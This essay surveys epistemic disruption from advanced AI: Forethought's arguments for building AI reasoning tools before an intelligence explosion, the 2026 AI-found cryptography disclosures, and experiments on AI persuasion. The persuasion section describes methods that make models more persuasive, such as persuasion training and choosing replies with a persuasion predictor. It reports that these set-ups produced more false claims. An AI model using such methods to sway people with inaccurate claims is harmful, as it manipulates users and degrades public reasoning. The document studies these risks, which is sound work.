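# Epistemic disruption and AI tools for collective decision-making in preparing for an intelligence explosion

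## What an intelligence explosion would do to public reasoning

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over research, including research on AI itself, and technological progress becomes many times faster than today. Researchers disagree about whether and when one will happen. If it does, parliaments, courts, newsrooms and voters will have to find out what is true and decide what to do much faster than they do now. The way people reason would change at the same time, because software that can do research can also write arguments, check claims, forecast events and give advice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls this change epistemic disruption ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). MacAskill, Moorhouse and others want people to build AI tools that help groups,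 institutions and states settle what is true and what to do, and to have them working before the explosion is under way.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By their March 2025 figures, AI labour at a fixed level of ability grew about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given quality fell tenfold each year and the hardware available for running models grew 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research. Once AI systems do as much research as people do, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate.

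Extra research effort brings diminishing returns, because each field gets harder as its easier discoveries are used up and because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years, close to a doubling every year, to yield a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. That still exceeds the requirement by a factor of about 1,000 after they raise it to 10,000-fold because experiments and laboratory equipment also limit research.

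These calculations assume that AI labour can replace nearly all human labour in research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that it will. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the steps come one after another, progress can be at most ten times faster, however much AI labour is available. If they must do a fifth, the limit is five times. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a related worry, about slow experiments, by treating progress as an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if drug trials take as long as ever.

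To show what a century of change in a decade would feel like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, about 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and far riskier course.

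An intelligence explosion could make research ten times faster, but people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and elections would still be held on their usual schedule. History could therefore take a different path, rather than the same path in less time, as it would if every process sped up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this mismatch by imagining a century of technological change at the ordinary speed, during which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

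A public inquiry might need two years to hear its witnesses and write its report. If change came at ten times the usual pace, the world would go through twenty years of ordinary change in that time. It would be like opening an inquiry in 1990, before the public had the web, and reporting in 2010, when people had smartphones. To face only two years' worth of change, the inquiry would have to finish in about 73 days. A four-year term of office would span forty years of change. Governments already struggle with the present pace of change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) reports that almost all the foreign policy experts in a survey of 350 agreed that governments are failing to keep up with AI.

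MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if its handling would significantly affect the value of present and future life. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship, the legal status of digital minds and the division of resources in space. Many of these challenges require decisions that would be hard to reverse, and an intelligence explosion would bring them in quick succession. Epistemic disruption is also on the list, and it matters especially because how well a society reasons affects how well it handles most of the other challenges.

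### The seven parts of epistemic disruption

Epistemic disruption, in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense, is the very large effect of advanced AI on individual and collective reasoning, through persuasion, fact-checking, forecasting and the arguments that AI systems generate themselves. The term covers good effects as well as bad ones. They name four developments that could damage a society's ability to make good decisions:

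- Super-persuasion: anyone can recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers for any claim, true or false.
- Stubbornness against persuasion: people who know this become wary of arguments in general, including sound ones.
- Viral ideologies: AI helps people find and refine ideas that spread well and resist correction, whether or not they are true.
- Ignoring new crucial considerations: AI-driven research uncovers truths that ought to change major plans, and institutions fail to take them seriously.

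And three that could improve it:

- Fact and argument checking: AI systems quickly add missing context to claims and point out manipulation, including manipulation by other AI systems.
- Automated forecasting: AI systems give testable probabilities for future events that are more accurate than those of the best human forecasters.
- Augmented and automated wisdom: AI advice improves on unaided human judgement about policy, strategy and ethics.

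Super-persuasion leads people to believe too much of what they hear, while stubbornness leads them to believe too little. A population can suffer from both, and stubbornness does harm even if propaganda never changes anyone's mind. People who know about deepfakes can already choose to doubt any picture from a source they do not recognise, and they will then doubt some genuine ones. Stubbornness also makes people more likely to neglect new considerations, because a surprising truth may look much like a clever falsehood.

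False and harmful ideas spread widely long before computers. Belief in witches, for example, led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. But people used to suffer when their false beliefs interfered with farming, trade or war, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that pressure to weaken as survival and success depend less on what people believe. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, a list of research projects on AI and knowledge, makes the same point about power. Groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but if they can hand every important decision to AI, their own beliefs could deteriorate without reducing their influence. Finnveden admits that nobody knows how much this pressure mattered in the past.

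The three benefits depend on AI systems earning trust. Anyone can check a forecaster's record once the events have happened, and mathematicians can check a proof. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that trust earned on such questions could carry over to more controversial ones. This is the weakest step in their optimistic argument, because a good record of forecasting elections does not show that a system is right about justice.

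They think the effect on reasoning will be mixed but probably positive overall. One reason they give is that users in an open and competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models, and developers will supply them. They acknowledge that the preference for honesty is an assumption, and another passage in the same paper gives reason to question it. Government officials could already take advice from impartial experts, they write, but choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. If people choose AI advisers in the same way, the market will reward flattery. The positive verdict is an informed guess, and the seven parts don't establish whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

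### Neighbouring ideas and a hard case

Epistemic disruption is broader than misinformation, which is false or misleading content. It also includes improvements in reasoning, and failures that occur even when every statement in circulation is true. For example, fact-checking cannot help a ministry that receives forty accurate but conflicting analyses in one morning and cannot tell which of them matter.

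In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own disempower the people trying to control them. Perfectly obedient systems would be enough to cause epistemic disruption, as long as some of the people giving the orders want to mislead others. The two risks are connected through human error. Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), attributes most takeover risk to "unforced errors", meaning mistakes by powerful people who do not want AI to take over but underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if people could be expected to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that danger.

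In gradual disempowerment, a scenario that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described in 2025, people voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent AI systems until they have little influence left over their governments, economies and cultures. Epistemic disruption, by contrast, may leave people with the formal power to decide, but it changes how accurate their beliefs are when they use that power. The two overlap when people delegate so much that they stop forming judgements at all.

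Suppose an AI system correctly advises a cabinet to close the country's gene-synthesis firms for a month, because a discovery made the week before lets buyers evade the safety checks on their orders. No minister can follow the technical reasoning, and a rival system has produced an equally fluent case for doing nothing. The ministers reject the advice because they know that AI can argue well for anything.

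The ministers' failure was a case of epistemic disruption because they resisted persuasion so stubbornly that they ignored a crucial consideration. The mere possibility of super-persuasion made them stubborn, even though nobody in the story was actually manipulating them. None of the neighbouring terms fits this failure, because the ministers accepted no false report, the AI system served them faithfully, and they kept the decision in their own hands.

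Their refusal may even have been reasonable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Say the ministers begin by giving such a warning a 10% chance of being true. In the past, true warnings came with a convincing case 90% of the time and false ones only 10% of the time. On hearing a convincing case, they should then have raised their estimate to 50%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

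Now suppose that AI can supply a convincing case for 90% of false warnings as well:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1

The estimate stays at 10% because the quality of the argument no longer indicates whether its conclusion is true. Ministers who would close an industry because of a good argument would do so just as readily for a manipulator. At 10%, a cheap precaution might still be worth taking, but closing an industry for a month is expensive.

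To do better, the cabinet needs evidence about the adviser as well as the argument. Finnveden says that people without the technical background or the time to judge an argument have to rely on track records and on endorsements from people or institutions they trust. A government with its own AI developers could also repeat the key experiments behind a company's claims about its system. Ministers can use either method in the week of the warning only if someone started preparing years earlier.

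### Where the idea came from

The early writing dealt with persuasion. In *Persuasion Tools*, a blog post labelled "speculation", Kokotajlo (2020) considered systems that would find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Kokotajlo expected slow progress, improving defences and a real but not massive decline in collective reasoning, and did not expect such tools to drive the world insane. Beth Barnes published the essay *Risks from AI Persuasion* in December 2021.

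Finnveden's two posts of 2024 discussed the possible benefits alongside the dangers. *Project ideas* pointed out that AI systems have an advantage over human experts, because researchers can control what an AI system has read and so can test repeatedly whether its methods reach the right answer to questions whose answers it has never seen. Finnveden's second post, from August 2024, treated "AI for epistemics" as a field with two branches, one that makes AI systems better at finding out what is true and another that gets people to trust the results neither too much nor too little.

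MacAskill and Moorhouse's March 2025 paper treated epistemic disruption as one challenge among many. By February 2026, the emphasis had moved to building tools. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series on tools that near-term AI could support, including systems that trace where a claim came from, forecasts on demand, and negotiation through a neutral intermediary that keeps each side's information confidential. Forethought invites developers to build on the series and expects that, in some cases, the most useful tools will look quite different from the sketches.

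Over the same years, many forecasters moved their dates closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that 2027 will bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will surpass experts so broadly, which may first require data from fields outside AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence and class it with electricity and the internet.

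## Why prepare now instead of leaving it to later AI

Waiting has obvious attractions. Next year's AI systems will probably forecast better, check facts more reliably and write software more cheaply than today's, so much of what people build now will soon look crude. The argument for starting anyway has four premises:

- Better reasoning helps with every other challenge of an intelligence explosion, including the unforeseen ones.
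- AI that can disrupt public reasoning may arrive before AI that can manage the disruption.
- Early conditions, good or bad, reinforce themselves.
- People can change the order in which AI capabilities arrive.

Early work on AI tools for collective decision-making is worthwhile only if better reasoning would help and people can make the tools arrive sooner. In that case, waiting does harm if either the disruption comes before the tools do or a bad start is hard to undo.

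### Help with every other challenge

Most preparation helps only with specific problems, as a stockpile of protective equipment would help in a pandemic but not in a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour improving decision-making because it would help with many grand challenges, including ones nobody has thought of yet. For example, a planner in 1925 could not have drafted a treaty on nuclear weapons, but could have tried to get the government to listen to physicists.

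In an argument about "unforced errors", Finnveden estimates that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the probability of an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement based on a short argument rather than data. The argument is that hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, so those who saw the danger clearly would try to avoid it. Finnveden notes in a footnote that well-informed people might still cause a takeover by racing each other, if each side feared a rival's victory about as much as a takeover. Finnveden expects that a state that saw a significant risk would stop such races at home, and is fairly optimistic that rival states would also stop if they all put the probability of takeover at 20% or more.

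That optimism is open to doubt. States that agreed about the danger would still have to trust each other to stop, and a shared estimate wouldn't create that trust. If the well-calibrated estimate of the risk turned out to be 5%, they might keep racing even with accurate beliefs. The figure also applies to a world in which people already reason well, and no tool will bring that about by itself. Suppose the risk is 10% and accurate beliefs would cut it to 4%. Tools that took people a tenth of the way to accurate beliefs would lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points, if the benefit grows in proportion. That would be an excellent result for a few software projects, but much less than halving the risk.

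Better reasoning also helps people with bad aims, since a would-be dictator can use good forecasts too. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Finnveden would spread the tools widely, so that AI companies, governments and opposition parties get them at about the same time and can check one another. The premise therefore holds when many people share the better reasoning, but much less when one group keeps it to itself.

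*Good AI epistemics as an offramp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the premise to the intelligence explosion itself. AI advisers with good judgement might conclude that they do not understand alignment or strategy well enough for AI to keep improving itself safely. They could then advise against going ahead and help people arrange a pause. But people would have to believe them, and a cabinet that assumes AI can argue well for anything might reject this advice too.

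### Disruption before the remedy

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to interfere with a society's reasoning may well arrive before anyone can use AI to govern such systems competently. One reason, as Finnveden points out, is that persuasion is easier to measure than truth. A developer can find out whether a conversation changed someone's mind by asking them before and after, but must already know the truth to find out whether it moved them closer to it. Developers can train AI systems most easily on what they can measure, so the systems will probably get good at persuasion first. Advertising also provides a financial incentive to work on persuasion. MacAskill and Moorhouse put annual spending on digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars, and advertisers find out quickly whether a message worked.

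None of this proves that the harm will come before the tools that could help. The same general models can argue, check facts and forecast, so any gap may be short.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer a broader argument for waiting, which holds that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. On this view, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) pursues goals that its developers did not intend, it will take over, and all other preparations will have been wasted. If it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the intended goals, it will solve the remaining problems better than people could.

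They accept that some problems can be left to later AI. It makes little sense to spend more on searching for drugs by hand if AI is about to transform drug discovery, and they would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. But epistemic disruption or a power grab could do its damage before any superintelligence exists to help. People who used AI of intermediate ability to seize a country would also control the more capable systems that came afterwards, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance.

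Some of the work also takes years, however capable the available AI is. Governments negotiate treaties slowly, politicians serve fixed terms, and leaders who have never thought about digital minds need time to understand them. In March 2025, when the paper appeared, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments have to change procurement and data privacy rules and train staff before any model's advice can inform decisions. Officials may also distrust or dislike the advice. Developers are already deciding whether AI advisers will flatter or challenge their users, through model specifications, which are documents describing how a model should behave. These early choices could carry over to superintelligent advisers.

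Finnveden concedes that an AI company that neglected forecasting and strategic analysis could still take them up later, because sufficiently capable AI will be easy to turn to such tasks. But the company would lose time, and the delay could be harmful if it led to mistakes just as the most powerful systems first appeared. So the case for early work is about a limited period when AI is strong enough to cause serious trouble but people cannot yet rely on it to fix it.

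### Why a good or bad start might last

Delay could do longer-lasting harm if early habits become hard to change. In an essay on the good, the bad and the ugly in AI's effects on reasoning, Forethought argues that a society's initial direction could have large compounding effects. People with good information and tools can recognise better ones, while people surrounded by bad information struggle to tell an improvement from another deception. The essay gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good reasoning that reinforced itself. Bad reasoning can also reinforce itself, as in cults that make members cut contact with relatives who question the group.

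AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train models on text that includes the output of earlier models, so errors in one generation can pass into the next. The first assistants people rely on also shape their expectations. If those assistants are flattering, users may find a blunter one unpleasant, and developers will see little demand for it.

People's willingness to support a method also depends on whether they have seen its conclusions. Those who sincerely believe their own views expect a truth-seeking method to confirm them, so they have reason to support it in advance. For example, two rival parties might agree today to let an AI system estimate the cost of every bill. If its estimates later led to the defeat of one party's favourite tax cut, that party would want to abolish the system. However, Finnveden notes that people who already distrust a similar method may be suspicious from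 the start.

The US Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office in the 1970s as a non-partisan source of forecasts. Finnveden suggests it as a model for an agency that would use AI to inform government decisions, but admits that the evidence for its success is thin. That evidence consists of a Wikipedia article and a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals.

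When AI models pass a bias to their successors through training data, the resulting feedback loop can still fade. If each generation inherits 80% of the previous one's bias, only a third is left after five generations. If each inherits 110%, because biased text attracts readers who then write more of it, the bias grows by 61% over the same five generations. Forethought supports its argument with historical examples but no measurements, so it is unclear which case is closer to reality. Developers who filter their training data carefully would lower the percentage inherited.

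In the past, other forces have kept societies from drifting to either extreme. Large-scale deception takes work and willing accomplices, and the more a government distorts the facts, the more opposition it can provoke. Keeping standards high also takes work, and people tend to neglect that work when nothing seems wrong. Societies also adapt. When the public gets better at spotting lies, liars become subtler, and when trust collapses, people find new ways to decide what to believe.

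Forethought expects AI to weaken these forces in two ways. First, AI can automate propaganda without accomplices who might refuse and fact-checking without volunteers who might lose interest, which makes both easier to sustain. Second, AI could change the flow of information much faster than people can adapt. Forethought concludes that public reasoning is fairly likely to become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

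There are limits to how much AI can improve or worsen people's judgment. Some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to predict, and nobody is infinitely suggestible. Events and foreign news reports expose some lies, although that becomes less likely if people get all their information through one assistant. Forethought also suspects that slow adaptation matters more when judgment is getting worse than when it is improving. For example, a tool that traces claims to their sources would help mainly because sources are hard to fake, so it would still help after liars adjusted to it.

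The case for preparing now depends mainly on the point about speed, which in turn depends on an intelligence explosion happening. If AI instead spreads as slowly as electricity did, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have decades to adjust, and a poor start will matter less.

### Changing the order of arrival

Differential development means deliberately speeding up protective uses of a technology relative to dangerous ones. One advantage is that a single team can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a harmful one usually requires wide agreement.

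Forethought hopes to make important AI applications arrive only modestly sooner. *AI Tools for Existential Security* acknowledges that companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, so nobody is likely to bring an important one forward by decades. The most obviously profitable applications might arrive only weeks or months sooner, but tools that have little commercial appeal or that few people have thought of could arrive many months or even years sooner.

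Even a small shift in timing could matter if it reversed the order of two developments. Suppose cheap mass persuasion becomes possible in March, and a reliable tool for tracing claims to their sources would normally come into use in September. Bringing the tool forward by seven months would put the defence in place first. If technology were moving at ten times its usual pace, the six months otherwise spent without that defence would contain five years of ordinary change.

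It is harder to say whether protective capabilities can be separated from dangerous ones. Finnveden suspects it would be good if AI improved faster at understanding the world, for example through forecasting, policy analysis and philosophy, than at building new technology, but is not confident of this. Engineers can usually test a design and try again, often with a precise mathematical model, while strategists get few such tests and have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Research into how to reason well without quick feedback should therefore help strategists more than engineers. Some research would speed up both kinds of work, and Finnveden recommends against one such project, on training models with AI-generated data, because it might advance AI in general so much that it did more harm than good.

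There is little direct evidence that outsiders can influence what AI companies do first. Finnveden can imagine the leading companies investing steadily in forecasting and strategic advice, or using their systems almost entirely for technical research. Being able to imagine both suggests that both are possible, but Finnveden admits it may only reflect ignorance about which will happen.

### Would good tools arrive anyway?

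If users prefer honest and reliable models, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, companies already have a reason to build them. Competition rewards accuracy where customers can check it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) accepts that forecasting probably already attracts enough investor interest, since anyone can compare a forecast with what happened.

Few professions have adopted the useful habit of giving explicit probabilities and tracking their accuracy, which is a discouraging precedent for AI forecasting. Finnveden guesses that the benefits were too small for newcomers with the habit to outcompete experienced professionals without it, and that the professionals were slow to change. Finnveden thinks AI forecasting should spread more easily, because developers are used to scoring their systems and because AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts.

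The market is least helpful when customers cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Forethought cites conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified a question or only feels satisfying. A company that trains its system on customer approval could end up selling answers that are persuasive rather than good. Developers of public-interest tools can therefore leave commercial forecasting largely to the market, but they have much less reason to leave philosophy or political advice to it.

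A different worry is that better models will make today's tools worthless. According to what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. A programmer might spend months designing a forecasting system that always looks up how often similar events have happened, then reads the news, then combines the two. Next year's model may do all of this unprompted and skip steps that aren't needed.

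Finnveden advises against building anything that industry will soon build better, but some work gains value as computing power grows. One example is software that writes large numbers of forecasting questions and later looks up the answers, because developers can use the questions to train and test any future model. Another is training a model on its data in date order, so that researchers can pause at a chosen year and ask the model about later events it has not read about. A developer has to choose that order before an expensive training run begins, and would want evidence from smaller trials that the order does not weaken the model.

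Experiments on people are even harder to postpone. Researchers may one day test an AI system's judgement using a model trained without data from the past three years, but they cannot make human volunteers forget those years. To learn which kinds of AI advice improve people's forecasts about the coming year, they have to collect forecasts now and wait a year to check them.

Forethought adds that a tool can be worth building even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, as long as it helps during a critical period or produces data for its successor. Otherwise it may make sense to wait, because people can spend their time on something else if AI will soon do the job cheaply.

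The strongest case for waiting comes from Forethought itself. *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that in 2024 the main obstacle to better tools was the quality of the underlying models. By April 2026 it was often just that nobody had put in the work. As AI takes over research and programming, that obstacle should shrink too, and anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

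Forethought nevertheless argues for starting now. The tools may become cheap to build only after people most need them. Cheap development would also remove an advantage that responsible organisations have now. A good misinformation tracker currently requires editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which these organisations tend to have more of than propagandists do. If computing power can replace that expertise, propagandists can buy it just as easily. Early products also attract users who may be reluctant to switch, even to something better. Some tool will have that advantage in any case, so Forethought would rather it be one built by people who worry about undeserved trust.

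Automated research speeds up some inputs more than others. A system that gives advice on wise decisions may need thousands of examples of human judgement, which people produce at their own pace. Researchers who want AI to learn how they work may have to record their discussions for months. A forecaster needs a year to build a record on year-ahead questions, however quickly its software was written. Automated programming therefore justifies putting off polished software, but not data collection, test design or the work of earning users' trust.

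MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that we would lose little from much of this preparation if the intelligence explosion never came. They compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. If anything, the comparison understates the case for these tools, because better forecasts and fact-checks would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

### AI discoveries in cryptography

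AI systems found cryptographic weaknesses in late 2026. AI companies disclosed two sets of findings within a few days and published the methods for only one. None of these writers discusses the case, but it illustrates how much the public's ability to judge such a discovery depends on what its discoverers publish.

The published findings concerned lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are very hard to search without a key. Cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break many older systems. On 16 November, Anthropic shared mathematical results, including a new quantum attack, with several experts. Its unreleased Claude models had found the attack, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). For days, AI and security researchers speculated about a "bombshell". On 30 November, Anthropic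 published the results, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG was a new panel of 21 experts (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

The panel found that the attack did not threaten the two US standards based on such lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack outperforms older ones only as the grid's building blocks get larger, but both standards keep the blocks at one size and add more of them for extra security. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. It expected someone to improve the attack soon, and recommended that organisations continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption.

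An outside expert quickly reached a similar conclusion. On 1 December, Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, on the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits, that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, seventeen days after the first experts saw the results, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), published a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security. In this case, checking kept up with the discovery, which is some evidence against the fear that disruption will come faster than the remedy.

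It helped that the claims were mathematical and that trained people were available to read them. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (July 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained why some AI-found attacks are easier to verify than others. If an attack recovers secret keys within hours, its discoverers can share the code for anyone to try. A theoretical speed-up is harder to confirm because, although a computer can check the proof, human experts often have to make sure that the theorem states what it appears to.

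Outsiders could not fully check even the published findings. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, but a failed search cannot be verified from its result alone. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

The second set of findings became public on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, The Record, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA's own notice called the discoveries a "significant threat".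 Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

Nobody told the public which systems were weak, so experts tried to work it out from the wording of the NSA advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that the older RSA system might serve as a stopgap. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautioned that a method missing from the NSA's recommended list is not necessarily insecure, because the agency typically recommends only one from each family.

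Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, issued a warning that mentioned "anything that uses RSA" (Constantin 2026, *Prince*). He later backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found unclear (2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical, were unrelated to the lattice results and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had also consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

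Secrecy made sense because a published method could have helped attackers before defenders had time to switch. The public also had some indirect evidence, since two rival companies had independently found weaknesses and both brought forward their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. But the public still had to take on trust which systems were safe, how practical an attack would be and whether the reassurance was justified.

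A better fact-checking tool could not have filled that gap, because the facts it needed were secret. Soghoian (2026) argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Two years earlier, Finnveden had proposed something similar for AI research in general. Technically skilled institutions with different political affiliations would verify claims, so that as many people as possible would trust at least one of them. Such an institution could examine secret findings on the public's behalf, but it would need staff, access and a reputation before the findings arrived.

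## How persuasive AI is, and whether truth has an advantage

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses their judgement, for example by inventing evidence or hiding a motive. The boundary is blurred because a speaker can mislead people using only true statements. Super-persuasion would be far more effective than skilled human persuasion, for both true and false claims. There would be demand for it, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that spending on propaganda is perhaps ten billion dollars a year.

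To judge how close AI is to super-persuasion, we need to know how far it moves opinions, how long the change lasts, and whether AI is as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Researchers have now run large experiments on all three, but they have much less evidence about how often people have persuasive conversations with AI outside experiments.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

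*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

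In the average set-up, people were 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points overall, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5. These figures are shifts in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides, so a 9-point effect might move a group's average from 45 to 54 on the scale.

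Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, but both percentages are relative to a fairly small starting effect. After training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, moved the average listener about 9 points along the scale, up from about 6. The best instructions raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made the small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. A propagandist with a modest budget could do the same and avoid the safeguards on commercial systems. The method added much less, about 0.6 points, to models that companies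 had already trained heavily.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the main run. An earlier experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), compared single written messages from 24 models and also found that further increases in size helped less and less.

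Personalisation mattered even less. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their view made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had predicted that personalised persuasion at scale could be "a dramatic force multiplier". The experiments did not test an assistant that has talked with someone every day for years, which would know much more about them.

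Factual claims made the biggest difference to persuasion. Instructions to supply evidence were the most effective, ahead of instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's values, and each additional factual claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using an AI system whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. But accuracy fell to 62% when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with evidence, compared with 78% when it had other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average.

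The false claims were probably a by-product of using so many facts, since a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes will use weaker ones than a model that needs only five. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up evidence, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

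Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the approach in real elections. Participants talked with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian or Polish elections. They found that conversations of only three to five exchanges changed candidate preferences more than video adverts usually do. A further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, also shifted opinions. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), pointed out that this happened even though the models were explicitly told to be truthful. The same instruction can therefore lead to more misinformation for one side if a model has better material for the other.

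#### Against human experts

The definition of super-persuasion compares AI with skilled people, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that comparison directly. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

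The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study their own transcripts and see what the AI would have written at each point. After eight hours of this coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI stopped being more persuasive than the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it down and limited its messages to about 55 words instead of 294. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. It might be smaller in speech, where people can't skim.

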